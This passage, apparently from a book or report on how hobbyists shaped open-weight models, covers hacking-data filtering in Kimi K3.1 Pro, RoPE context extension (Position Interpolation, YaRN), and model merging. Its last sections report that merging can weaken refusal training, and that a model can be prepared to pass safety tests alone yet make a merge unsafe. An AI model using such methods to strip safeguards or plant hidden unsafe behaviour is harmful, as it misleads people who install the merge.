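Filtering is harder where the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes, as Lermen and colleagues had objected. Hacking is an obvious case, because people who defend computer systems need to understand attacks. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot nonetheless removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) puts in the three-trillion-parameter class. The model scored 81 percent on a hacking test instead of 90.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

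The cut doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and removing its refusals alone will not restore the lost skill. But the model still passes about four-fifths of the tasks, far more than the 33 percent that its predecessor, Kimi K3, passed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably left in place whatever K3 had learned about attacks. Someone with suitable examples and enough computing power could also try to train the missing skill back in.

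## Longer context windows without retraining, summer 2023

Besides memory and refusals, hobbyists running LLaMA at home were limited by the length of text it could handle. Meta had trained the model on passages of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, and it produced gibberish when a story or conversation grew much longer. In late June 2023, a pseudonymous hobbyist, kaiokendev, and a team at Meta independently published the same one-line fix. A Reddit user improved on it within days and two months later was the first author of a research paper on the subject.

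Laboratories had no clear lead in finding the method for lengthening context windows. By von Hippel's reasoning, they should have found it first, because nearly everybody wants a longer context window, including the companies that sell chatbots.

### How rotary encoding marks positions

A transformer predicts the next token partly by comparing tokens with one another, a step called attention. For each token, a layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To score how much one token should draw on another, the layer multiplies each number in the first token's query by the matching number in the second token's key, then adds up the products. That sum doesn't depend on where the two tokens are in the text.

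Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, brings in the positions by rotation. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. LLaMA's queries and keys have d = 128 numbers each, which makes 64 pairs. Numbering the pairs from i = 0 to 63, the angle for a token at position m is

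m × θᵢ, where θᵢ = b^(−2i/d) and the base b is 10,000

The first pair turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, per token, so it completes a circle roughly every six tokens. Each later pair turns more slowly, and the last would need about 54,400 tokens for a full circle. Rather like the hands of a clock, the fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow ones show roughly how far apart distant tokens are.

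When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, both arrows have turned, and pair i adds this to the score:

A × cos( (m − n) × θᵢ + φ )

A and φ depend on what the two tokens are. Their positions matter only through the distance m − n, so two words ten tokens apart get the same treatment on the first page as on the third.

### Why longer texts break the model

Even if only distance matters, a model can fail on texts longer than those it was trained on. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, trace this failure to the slow pairs. LLaMA's last pair turns by less than 14 degrees over 2,048 tokens but by 54 degrees over 8,192, which includes angles that never came up in training. Training kept the sum of the 64 waves within reasonable limits only for the distances it covered, and at longer distances the scores can become enormous.

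LLaMA models fail abruptly when given more than the 2,048 tokens of context they were trained on. In the Meta paper *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured the smallest model's perplexity on a collection of books as 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of context and over 1,000 with 4,096. Further training on longer texts extended the usable context very slowly. After 10,000 steps, the model could find a number hidden in a text only if it was within the last 2,560 tokens.

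### The same fix from a hobbyist and from Meta

Before finding the fix, kaiokendev had tried several ideas from research papers, such as training with randomly spaced positions, without success. A talk by the researcher Ofir Press then gave kaiokendev the idea that a model might memorise the positions it sees in training. To test this, kaiokendev restarted the position count after 2,048, and LLaMA stayed coherent past 3,000 tokens. Giving several tokens in a row the same position worked better. The final version multiplied every position by a quarter, so that 8,192 tokens fitted into the range the model was trained on. The factor of four came from OpenAI's habit of quadrupling its own context windows.

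An account of these experiments was online by 25 June, and kaiokendev used the method in a fine-tuned model called SuperHOT. On 27 June kaiokendev learned that Meta had published the same idea. *Transformer Path to Upgrade* (Su, 2023), written on 6 July, described the two discoveries as almost simultaneous.

Meta's team called the method Position Interpolation. If L is the old window, L′ the new one and s = L′/L, the model treats position m as m/s. (One equation in *YaRN* misprints this as m × s.)

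Chen and colleagues tested position interpolation on up to 128 data-centre graphics cards, a scale no hobbyist could match. With the window stretched to 8,192 tokens, the smallest LLaMA model had a perplexity of 16.10 before further training. After 1,000 training steps, this fell to 6.95, better than the original model's score with a quarter of the context. The model lost some ability on short texts. Its score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 76.1 to 73.2 with the 8,192-token window and to 64.7 with a 32,768-token one.

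They also gave a mathematical reason for the method's stability. Between two neighbouring whole-number positions where the model works well, the attention score must stay close to a straight line. Its largest possible deviation from that line is about 600 times smaller than the best known limit on scores at unseen distances. But this is only an upper limit on the error, and Peng and colleagues later found that it did not predict the models' behaviour well.

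The hobbyist published at least two days before Meta. Meta may still have had the idea first, since its experiments, on models with up to 65 billion weights, presumably took some time. It is not very surprising that both found the same answer. They were trying to extend the context window of the same model, and in 2021 researchers had interpolated the positions in an image model so that it could take larger pictures.

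### Raising the base

Position Interpolation slows every pair by the same factor, although only the slow pairs reach unfamiliar angles in a longer text. The fast pairs already go round many times within 2,048 tokens, so slowing them has no benefit. With s = 4, the first pair turns by 14 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57, which makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart.

Within days of the Meta paper, and no later than 6 July, a Reddit user proposed slowing the pairs unevenly. bloc97 (2023), in *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, left the positions alone and raised the base from b to

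b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

The formula follows from two requirements. The first pair should keep its speed, which happens automatically, because θ₀ is 1 whatever the base. The last pair should slow down by exactly s, as under Position Interpolation. Its exponent is −(d−2)/d, so the new base has to satisfy

b′^((d−2)/d) = s × b^((d−2)/d)

Raising both sides to the power d/(d−2) gives the formula. For b = 10,000, d = 128 and s = 4,

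b′ = 10,000 × 4^(128/126) ≈ 40,900

Pair i now slows by a factor of 4^(i/63), which is 1 for the first pair, about 2 for the middle pairs and 4 for the last.

The change took three lines of code. bloc97 tested it on 40 long prompts with the smallest LLaMA model and found that, without fine-tuning, perplexity worsened much less than with SuperHOT's uniform compression. "I just derived this formula during lunch and experimented with it," bloc97 wrote in the post. bloc97 also pasted most of the Meta paper, over 6,000 tokens, into a larger chatbot built on LLaMA and asked questions about it. The chatbot correctly answered that the training had taken 1,000 steps but garbled the factor of 600.

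The formula overestimated the usable window, however. In jxy's *Implement customizable RoPE*, the July 2023 proposal that brought adjustable bases to llama.cpp, rough tests with a base of 40,000 gave a usable window of about 5,300 tokens, while the formula implies 8,192. The shortfall comes from the pairs between the middle and the end. The 49th, for instance, turned by at most 117 degrees in training. With the raised base it reaches 163 degrees at 8,192 tokens, which is again outside the range covered in training. bloc97's own graph had used a setting of 8 to get the window that SuperHOT got with 4.

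Users therefore searched for good settings by hand. One of them, FNsi, tried about a dozen bases on a home-made model at 16,384 tokens. Perplexity on the first stretch of text fell from 6.77 at a base of 57,200 to 5.35 at 70,000, then rose to 5.80 at 120,000. Gerganov, who ran llama.cpp, at first held off merging the change because new methods were "popping up by the hour", but he merged it on 15 July.

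One of those methods came from a Reddit user called emozilla. A fixed s slightly harms short texts, which need no stretching at all. emozilla's "dynamic" version recalculates it as the text grows:

s = max(1, current length / L)

LLaMA then works exactly as before up to 2,048 tokens, and at 6,000 tokens s is about 2.9.

A longer window also needs more memory, because the model stores keys and values for all earlier tokens. jxy put this storage at 25 GB for 32,768 tokens in a model with 13 billion weights, several times the size of the model at four bits per weight.

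### Treating each frequency separately

bloc97's next proposal, a correction posted on GitHub, dealt with the unfamiliar angles directly. It sorts the pairs by how many full circles each completes within the original window. A pair that completes more than 32 keeps its speed, because it tells the model only how far apart nearby tokens are. A pair that completes less than one slows by the full factor s, because any larger angle would be new to the model. Pairs in between get a blend of the two. In LLaMA, this leaves the first 17 pairs unchanged, fully slows the last 23 and partly slows the 24 in the middle.

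The table shows how many tokens five of the pairs need for a full circle when s is 4.

| Pair | Original | Position Interpolation | Raised base | By frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 17th | 63 | 251 | 89 | 63 |
| 33rd | 628 | 2,510 | 1,270 | 2,060 |
| 49th | 6,280 | 25,100 | 18,100 | 25,100 |
| 64th | 54,400 | 218,000 | 218,000 | 218,000 |

*YaRN*, released on 31 August, combined this treatment with a second change. Before turning attention scores into shares that add up to one, the model multiplies them by 1/t, where

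√(1/t) = 0.1 × ln(s) + 1

With s = 4, this raises the scores by about 30 percent, so the model gives more weight to the highest-scoring tokens. That plausibly helps when attention is spread over more tokens, but Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to experimental results rather than deriving it.

The paper's first two authors were the Reddit users bloc97 (Bowen Peng) and emozilla (Jeffrey Quesnelle), who by then both listed Nous Research, an AI company, as their affiliation. They had tested all four methods on LLaMA with ten long mathematical documents. The table gives the perplexities.

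| Method | 8,192 tokens, no fine-tuning (s = 4) | 16,384 tokens, no fine-tuning (s = 8) | 16,384 tokens, after 400 steps (s = 16) | 32,768 tokens, after 400 steps (s = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position Interpolation | 6.18 | over 10 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| Raised base | over 10 | over 10 | 3.21 | 8.49 |
| By frequency | 4.11 | 5.79 | 3.12 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.65 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

YaRN performed best in each of these tests. *YaRN* also claims in its abstract that the method needs 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than previous methods. A direct comparison on Llama 2, with the window doubled to 8,192 tokens, supports the second figure. YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 after 400 steps, and Position Interpolation reached 3.34 after 1,000. But YaRN used only 2.5 times less data in that comparison, so the result does not show a tenfold saving in tokens.

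The paper's conclusion that YaRN has "no downsides" compared with Position Interpolation is roughly fair, but stretching the window still reduced performance. With LLaMA's window stretched 16 times, the score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 35.7 to 30.0 with YaRN and to 25.9, close to guessing, with Position Interpolation. Adjusting by frequency without changing the attention scores did better than either, at 32.7. Llama 2 lost much less, going from 43.8 to 41.7 with a window of 128,000 tokens.

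### The argument in llama.cpp

Outsiders could check these claims because the discussion took place in public. In July, cebtenzzre began adding the frequency-based method to llama.cpp in *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling* (2023). The early results were poor. With a compressed LLaMA at 8,192 tokens, Position Interpolation had a perplexity of 10.39 (lower is better), the new method 9.24, and a hand-tuned mixture of mild compression and a raised base 7.03. After cebtenzzre switched to the full YaRN method, a test at 16,384 tokens gave perplexities of 117 for Position Interpolation, 86 for YaRN and 35 for the mixture. Gerganov saw no compelling reason to include YaRN.

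Quesnelle then found two bugs in the llama.cpp version. With both fixed, Llama 2 at 16,384 tokens scored 6.60 with YaRN and 54.48 with Position Interpolation. This comparison somewhat overstates YaRN's advantage, because both settings compressed positions by a factor of eight when four would have been enough. The hand-tuned mixture still did better than plain YaRN, at 6.19. Adding YaRN to the mixture lowered the score to 5.89, although Peng had expected any change of base to make YaRN worse. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned with YaRN reached 5.15.

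Gerganov's other objection was that low perplexity does not prove that a model uses distant text. A model that retains only the last few pages can still predict the next word well. Peng pointed to a test in which the model has to find a five-digit number hidden in pages of repeated filler. YaRN's longest-window models succeeded 99.4 percent of the time. Gerganov suspected that a model that discarded old tokens would also pass, because the filler was repetitive. Peng replied that his team had tried something similar and got 0 percent. Gerganov ran his own test, found that such a model failed, and wrote that his expectation had been wrong. The change was merged on 1 November, according to cebtenzzre's GitHub page.

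Perplexity can also understate how well a model handles long text. Peng and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, got worse at predicting text beyond 100,000 tokens but could still find a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of text.

### Was the neural tangent kernel an explanation?

The "NTK" in bloc97's title stands for neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool for describing how very wide neural networks learn. In 2020 Tancik and colleagues used it to show that a network given a single number, such as a coordinate, struggles to learn fine detail unless that number is first turned into a set of waves, some of them fast. Rotary encoding also turns a single number, the token's position, into waves. bloc97 reasoned that slowing the fast waves would hide the order of neighbouring tokens from the model, and that slowing them enough would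 make even fine-tuning fail.

This was a good reason to try uneven scaling, but it doesn't explain why it worked. The theory is about how networks learn, whereas the Reddit post reported an improvement in a model that had not been fine-tuned. bloc97 was surprised that it worked so well without fine-tuning, and expected fine-tuning to help even more. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI reports that the raised base did worse than Position Interpolation after fine-tuning. But the table of perplexities shows that after 400 steps the raised base was still ahead at 16,384 tokens and fell behind only at the full 32,768, where the unfamiliar angles would do the most harm.

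In July, Su derived the formula from an analogy with number bases, without using the neural tangent kernel. Three decimal digits can represent numbers up to 999. To fit numbers twice as large, one could halve them all, but neighbours would then be only half a unit apart in the last digit. Position Interpolation is like this halving. Raising the base is like switching to base 16, where three digits reach 4,095 and neighbours still differ by a whole unit.

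*YaRN* contains a testable explanation. If fast pairs need to keep their speed and slow pairs must not pass their trained angles, a method that follows both rules should beat one that breaks either. After fine-tuning, it did, with a perplexity of 2.81 at 32,768 tokens, compared with 3.57 and 8.49 for the other methods. The evidence without fine-tuning is mixed. At 8,192 tokens with s = 8, raising the base gave a lower perplexity (4.24) than the treatment by frequency (5.33), and YaRN won only with its extra change to the attention scores. The end of August 2023 is a fair date for the first explanation, though that explanation was partial.

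The first measurement came much sooner than it had for step-by-step prompting, which went over a year without a controlled test. bloc97's post was both the first use of the new method and the first measurement of it, comparing it with the old method on the same model and prompts. The explanation followed about two months later. It helped that kaiokendev and bloc97 both worked from the research literature, and that bloc97 could derive a formula as well as try one out. LeCun's rule that practice comes before theory fits this case only loosely, because the idea for the experiment came from theory, even though theory did not explain the result.

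### What later models and theory made of it

Companies adopted the changes before *YaRN* came out. Qwen-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used emozilla's dynamic version. Meta gave Code Llama a base of 1,000,000 and trained it on passages of 16,000 tokens, which let it handle about 100,000. *YaRN* classifies this as bloc97's method, but Meta called it "adjusted base frequency" and chose the number directly. The shared operation does not prove that Meta took it from Reddit.

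Later research qualified the idea that a higher base is better. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) found that lowering the base also helped Llama 2 with longer texts if the model was then fine-tuned. A lower base makes the slow pairs rotate faster, so more of them complete a full circle during training and have no unfamiliar angles left. But *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derived a minimum base for any given window. It argues that a model's ability to favour similar tokens over random ones fades with distance, and does so too early if the base is too low. Experiments on three models supported the limit. Both results may hold if a model with a low base can still predict text well but struggles to find distant details, much as Gerganov had feared of YaRN.

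Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complained in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* that few papers had tried to show comprehensively how these methods work inside the model. Model developers kept using them anyway. Meta's Llama 3.1 came with its own scaling factors for the pairs, which improve results beyond 8,192 tokens, according to llama.cpp's *llama : add support for llama 3.1 rope scaling factors*.

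Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LongRoPE2*, suggest that the slowest pairs get too little training, which would explain why models still encounter unfamiliar angles after the existing corrections. They set the scaling factors by evolutionary search, trying many combinations and keeping those with which the model best predicts the parts of a text that depend on distant details.

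## Merging models by combining their weights, 2022–2025

Hobbyists also made new models out of existing ones. If two people have fine-tuned the same model for different purposes, anyone with both sets of weights can average them and get a third model, with no further training. This is the simplest form of model merging. Researchers had discovered and largely explained the principle before hobbyists took it up. Hobbyists applied it first to image generators and then to language models. They built tools that made merging easy, and they produced thousands of merged models.

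### Averaging before the hobbyists

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small, noisy steps. Work published in 1988 and 1992 showed that averaging the weights over successive steps reaches a good solution faster, according to *Model Merging*, a 2025 conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone. In 1996 Utans averaged the weights of several networks to imitate an ensemble, which averages its members' predictions. An ensemble is often more accurate than a single network but requires running every member, while averaging the weights leaves only one network to run.

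But averaging two good networks can easily produce a useless one. To test when averaging works, Frankle and colleagues in 2019 trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies separately with different random noise. If the copies had split too early, mixtures of their weights performed badly. After enough shared training, every mixture worked about as well as the copies. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, because a straight line joins the two solutions without passing through worse ones. In 2020 Neyshabur and colleagues found the same pattern in models fine-tuned separately from one trained model.

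In March 2022, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues used weight averaging to make fine-tuned models more accurate in *Model soups*. A team usually fine-tunes a model many times with different settings, keeps the best version and discards the rest. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and tested them on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. The best version scored 80.38 percent, and a model made by averaging the weights of all 72 scored 79.97. They also made a "greedy soup", which starts with the best version and adds the others to the average one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on a separate set of images does not fall. It scored 81.03 percent. A soup made from versions of a larger model set a record of 90.94 percent.

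### Merging image generators, from September 2022

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns text into pictures, came out in August 2022. Hobbyists soon fine-tuned it for particular styles, such as anime or photorealism, and wanted to combine them. A user called moorehousew wrote a merging tool for the most popular web interface to the model, and its maintainer accepted the code (AUTOMATIC1111, in *Add support for checkpoint merging*). A copy of the project's files, *Stable Diffusion web UI*, dates the change to 25 September 2022. The user chose two models, A and B, and set a slider α between 0 and 1. The program then calculated each weight as

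new weight = (1 − α) × weight in A + α × weight in B

It also offered a second method called "Sigmoid", which replaced α with α² × (3 − 2α). Setting the slider to 0.3 with Sigmoid therefore gave the same result as setting it to 0.216 with the first method. Sigmoid could not make any merge that the first method couldn't, but someone comparing pictures by eye could easily have thought that it did.

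Hobbyists also learned which models to combine. In *Model Merging*, a manual page for another Stable Diffusion program, cmdr2 (2023) told users to merge only models of similar type, such as version 1.4 with 1.4 or 1.5, but not with 2.0. The advice was sound, although the page gave no reason for it. A hobbyist called bbc-mc wrote a tool for mixing each block of the network in a different proportion, and Xynon and Xerxemi automated the process in *auto MBW rt*.

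According to *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), the most popular Stable Diffusion models were for some time merges made by enthusiasts. Amazon researchers studied averaging such models in *Diffusion Soup* (Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024), nearly two years after the web interface had offered it to everyone. Hobbyists therefore seem to have averaged image generators first, but at least some of them used research code. SourcePulse's *merge-models* describes a merging script that borrows from both the web interface and wise-ft, an academic program from the same code collection as *Model soups*.

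### Task vectors and conflicting signs

A plain average mixes everything in the two models, including the large part that fine-tuning never changed. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, published that December, worked with the changes instead. They subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and called the result a task vector. To combine models A and B, they calculated

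merged model = original model + λ × (task vector A + task vector B)

With λ = ½, this is the plain average. A larger λ keeps more of each change.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately for eight tasks. Adding two of the resulting task vectors to the original model gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9 percent of the specialised models' accuracy. Adding all eight kept 91.2 percent. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted that task vector from the original model. The toxic share of the model's output fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered.

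Adding task vectors works less well when fine-tuning has changed the same weight in opposite directions in two models. The table shows how fine-tuning changed three weights in each model, and two ways of combining those changes.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in B | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
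| Signs resolved | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Both models made a substantial change to the third weight, but the average leaves it almost where it started. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a way round this:

1. Trim: keep only the largest changes in each model, typically the top 20 percent, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the changes and see whether the total is positive or negative.
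3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign.

The last row of the table leaves out the trimming. For the third weight, the changes sum to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the merged model keeps B's negative change in full and drops A's positive one. The method therefore assumes that larger changes matter more. Yadav and colleagues had some evidence for this, since models that kept only their largest 20 percent of changes performed about as well as before.

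Yadav and colleagues trained several versions of T5-large, a Google text model, each for a different task. The separate versions averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. Merging them with a plain average lowered the score to 59.6. With settings tuned on separate data, task arithmetic scored 73.3 and TIES 76.9, so TIES was the best of the three merging methods but still about 12 points worse than keeping the models separate. On a smaller T5 model, with no tuning, task arithmetic scored 73.2 and TIES 69.7.

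### Why the models need a common ancestor

Each layer of a network contains units, and each unit computes a number using its own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each passes on one of two inputs. A second network, trained from scratch, might learn the same two units in the opposite order. If the weights in its next layer are swapped to match, the two networks give identical answers. But averaging the two networks' weights gives both units the weights (0.5, 0.5). Both units then output the average of the two inputs, so the merged network loses the difference between them.

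cmdr2's rule worked because models fine-tuned from a common ancestor start with their units in the same order, and a little further training rarely rearranges them. Researchers have also written programs that match up the units of unrelated networks before averaging, but *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that these have been much less successful and much less widely used.

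Models descended from the same base model cannot always be merged. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 much further on code. In *Model-GLUE*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues classed three models built on Code Llama as unmergeable with ordinary Llama 2 models because the two groups' weights were no longer similar enough. They also found that some mergeable models made the result worse, so they tested each candidate before keeping it, much as the greedy soup method does.

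The common-ancestor rule explains why two models can share a set of weights, but not why the changes for different tasks interfere so little. Their effects would add up if fine-tuning changed a model's output roughly in proportion to the change in its weights, but this cannot be the whole explanation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested the idea by replacing image models with versions that behaved in exactly that way, and merging these versions gave markedly lower accuracy.

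### MergeKit and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Charles Goddard, a former NASA and Apple engineer, became interested in merging language models but found that the research papers seldom came with usable code, so he wrote his own program, MergeKit, and released it in 2023. MacCarthy (2024), in *Arcee AI + mergekit*, quotes him as saying he published it because he could run only so many experiments himself, but with the right tools thousands of people could try different models, methods and settings. Goddard joined Arcee, an AI company, in February 2024, so by the definition used here he was an amateur when he wrote the program but not when he published the paper about it.

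MergeKit loads only the weights it needs for each step, so it can merge large models on a laptop without a graphics card. Users describe a merge in a short text file, which others can copy and alter. The program offers plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and several other methods. It can also stack layers from different models, as in the popular Goliath-120B.

One merging method came from a GitHub user called Digitous, who applied SLERP, a technique from computer animation, to language models. When two sets of weights have the same length but point in different directions, their average is shorter than either. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71. SLERP follows an arc instead of a straight line and gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1.

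Goddard and colleagues tested several methods by merging Meditron, a medical version of Llama 2, with Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Medical licensing exam | Medical entrance exam | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chatbot | 35.9 | 35.5 | 46.4 |
| Meditron | 38.4 | 24.1 | 33.1 |
| Weighted average | 39.1 | 36.7 | 48.4 |
| SLERP | 39.2 | 36.9 | 48.0 |
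| TIES | 38.7 | 32.3 | 45.0 |
| TIES with random dropping | 36.4 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

The weighted average beat both parents on all six benchmarks in the study, although some of the margins could be due to chance. SLERP did no better overall, and the more elaborate methods did worse. One of these, DARE-TIES, discards a random share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. The paper says that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests, but the DARE-TIES merge scored two points lower than Meditron on the licensing exam.

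Many hobbyists designed their merges to rank well on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ranked open-weight models by their average score on six benchmarks. On 15 March 2024, merges made up 20 percent of the top 50 models and 34 percent of the top 100, according to Goddard and colleagues. The highest-ranked merge was 17th, so Akiba and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that month that merges "dominated" the leaderboard. Most of the models ranked above that merge were much larger, however, and a merge ranked first among models with about 7 billion weights, which hobbyists could run at home.

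### How much of the gain was real?

The leaderboard's questions and answers were public, so they could have been in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A merged model has no training data of its own, but it can inherit whatever the models it combines have memorised.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, looked for contamination through its effect on scores. They had GPT-4 Turbo reword benchmark questions and write new ones of the same kind, then tested 20 models from established developers on both the original and new questions to see how the scores usually relate. In their illustration, a model that scores 60 percent on the new questions should score 37 percent on the original ones, which are harder. If it scores 72 percent on the originals, the extra 35 points are inflation.

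Researchers found that the scores of the leaderboard's top three models with 7 billion weights were inflated by more than 10 percent, and named selection and merging as likely causes. They also found high contamination in the original Mistral 7B, a common ancestor of merges from that period.

Choosing the merge with the best test score can inflate that score even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose 100 merges would each solve 70 percent of school math problems in the long run. On the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If their errors were independent, the best of the 100 would typically score about 3 points too high. Merges with the same parents tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect of one round would be smaller. But people also merged the winners again, and each round could inflate the scores a little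 more.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed Dekoninck and colleagues' results for 47 public models and found that switching to reworded questions moved no model more than three places in the ranking. But these models came from developers' own families, such as Llama and Qwen, and contamination had raised their scores by similar amounts. A ranking changes only when some models are much more contaminated than others. When Xiao and Cheng added a model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test, it fell 17 places once the questions were reworded. Merges that people had picked for their leaderboard scores are more likely to resemble that model than the other 47.

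Nobody has worked out how much of the merges' overall gains came from inflated scores, and a test of three models isn't enough to determine it. The leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that merging improves models. The medical merges are somewhat better evidence, because a plain average of two parent models leaves few versions to choose from.

### Searching for recipes

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo replaced the hobbyists' trial and error with an automatic search. To build a model that could solve math problems in Japanese, they started from one Japanese model and two English math models, all derived from Mistral 7B. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The Japanese model scored 9.6 percent, and the two math models scored 18.4 and 30.0 percent.

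For each parent, their program chose how much of its task vector to keep and how heavily to weight it. The program merged the models, scored the result on 1,069 practice problems, and used the scores to choose better settings, for 1,000 trials in all. The best merge scored 52.0 percent on 250 separate test problems. It also scored 70.5 on a general test of Japanese, compared with 66.1 for the Japanese parent.

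With settings from a well-known guide to merging, the same method, DARE-TIES, scored 35.2 percent and ordinary TIES scored 4.4 percent, so the choice of method and settings mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning each parent on the practice problems, instead of merging them, reached at most 43.2 percent, so the extra data does not explain all of the merge's advantage. The Japanese parent had been trained further on 100 billion tokens, which suggests that careful settings can sometimes make up for the kind of distance that ruled out Code Llama.

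Large companies have also used merging. According to Raffel and colleagues, Cohere built Command A, a 2025 model for businesses, by merging models it had trained for different tasks and languages. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) describes reusing the intermediate versions of a model that a developer saves during training and usually throws away. Searching over weighted averages of these versions produced combinations that often outperformed every individual version, and even versions that were bad at some tasks could improve the result.

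### What the amateurs added

Researchers, not amateurs, discovered the principle. Utans averaged networks in 1996, Frankle and colleagues tested an explanation in 2019, and *Model soups* measured the benefit six months before the Stable Diffusion tool appeared. Theory therefore came before widespread use, contrary to LeCun's rule. The case does not fit von Hippel's account very well either, because merging is especially useful to people who cannot afford to train models but was developed by researchers who could.

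The amateurs' main contribution was to make merging cheap and try it on a much larger scale. Ilharco and colleagues had searched 427 public models for useful task vectors, but the ones they found raised the average score on four language tasks only from 78.1 to 78.6. MergeKit's users made thousands of merges, shared their recipes and found combinations that nobody had planned. They also left researchers a practical problem to solve. Akiba and colleagues began their search because people regarded merging as "a form of black art or alchemy". But many of the merges were hard to learn from, because hobbyists chose their models with the same public tests they used to show improvement.

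### Whether a merge inherits unsafe behaviour

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so merging can weaken it like any other change. Averaging a chatbot with a model that never had such training halves the change, and the merged model has to be tested to find out whether it still refuses the requests it should.

When all the parent models refuse harmful requests, the merged model usually does too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a test of merges made from all ten pairs of five such models. Without a jailbreak, the merged models complied with almost none of the harmful requests.

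Results are worse when one parent lacks the training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging Google's and Alibaba's chatbots with their own raw versions in different proportions. As the share of the raw model grew, scores on a test of avoiding toxic text fell to about the raw model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Alibaba's model, so merging had weakened the restraint without adding knowledge. The paper argues that this creates no new risk because anyone can already download the raw model. That may be true of a deliberate attacker, but there is a new risk for someone who installs a merge expecting it to behave like the original chatbot.

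*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that someone can prepare a model that passes safety tests by itself but makes a merge unsafe. Merging can also make a model safer, as Ilharco and colleagues' experiment with toxic text suggests. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safer model to restore refusals that fine-tuning has damaged, but it warns that the merged model may inherit other flaws from either model.

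The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing the merged model itself, including with deliberate attacks. The Open LLM Leaderboard gave hobbyists little reason to do this. Its six benchmarks covered science, common sense, general knowledge, common misconceptions, working out what pronouns refer to, and school mathematics, so a merged model could stop refusing harmful requests without dropping in the rankings.

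## Repeating a model's own layers, 2023–2026

By late 2023, hobbyists had found that they could alter a model by running some of its layers twice, without further training or weights from other models. The model then does more computation for each token. In mid-2024, one hobbyist used this method to reach the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In researchers' later tests, plain repetition usually made models worse, and gentler versions helped a little. Nobody has yet settled why repeating layers works when it does.

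### Goliath and SOLAR, late 2023

On 10 November 2023 a hobbyist called Alpindale released Goliath-120B. According to OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023), it combined Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tuned versions of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama. Alpindale built it with Goddard's MergeKit, and a user called Undi95 helped with the proportions. Alpindale stacked runs of about 16 layers, taken from each model in turn, instead of averaging the two models. Each run began at an earlier depth than the previous run had reached, so the internal state passed through many depths twice, once in each model's version.

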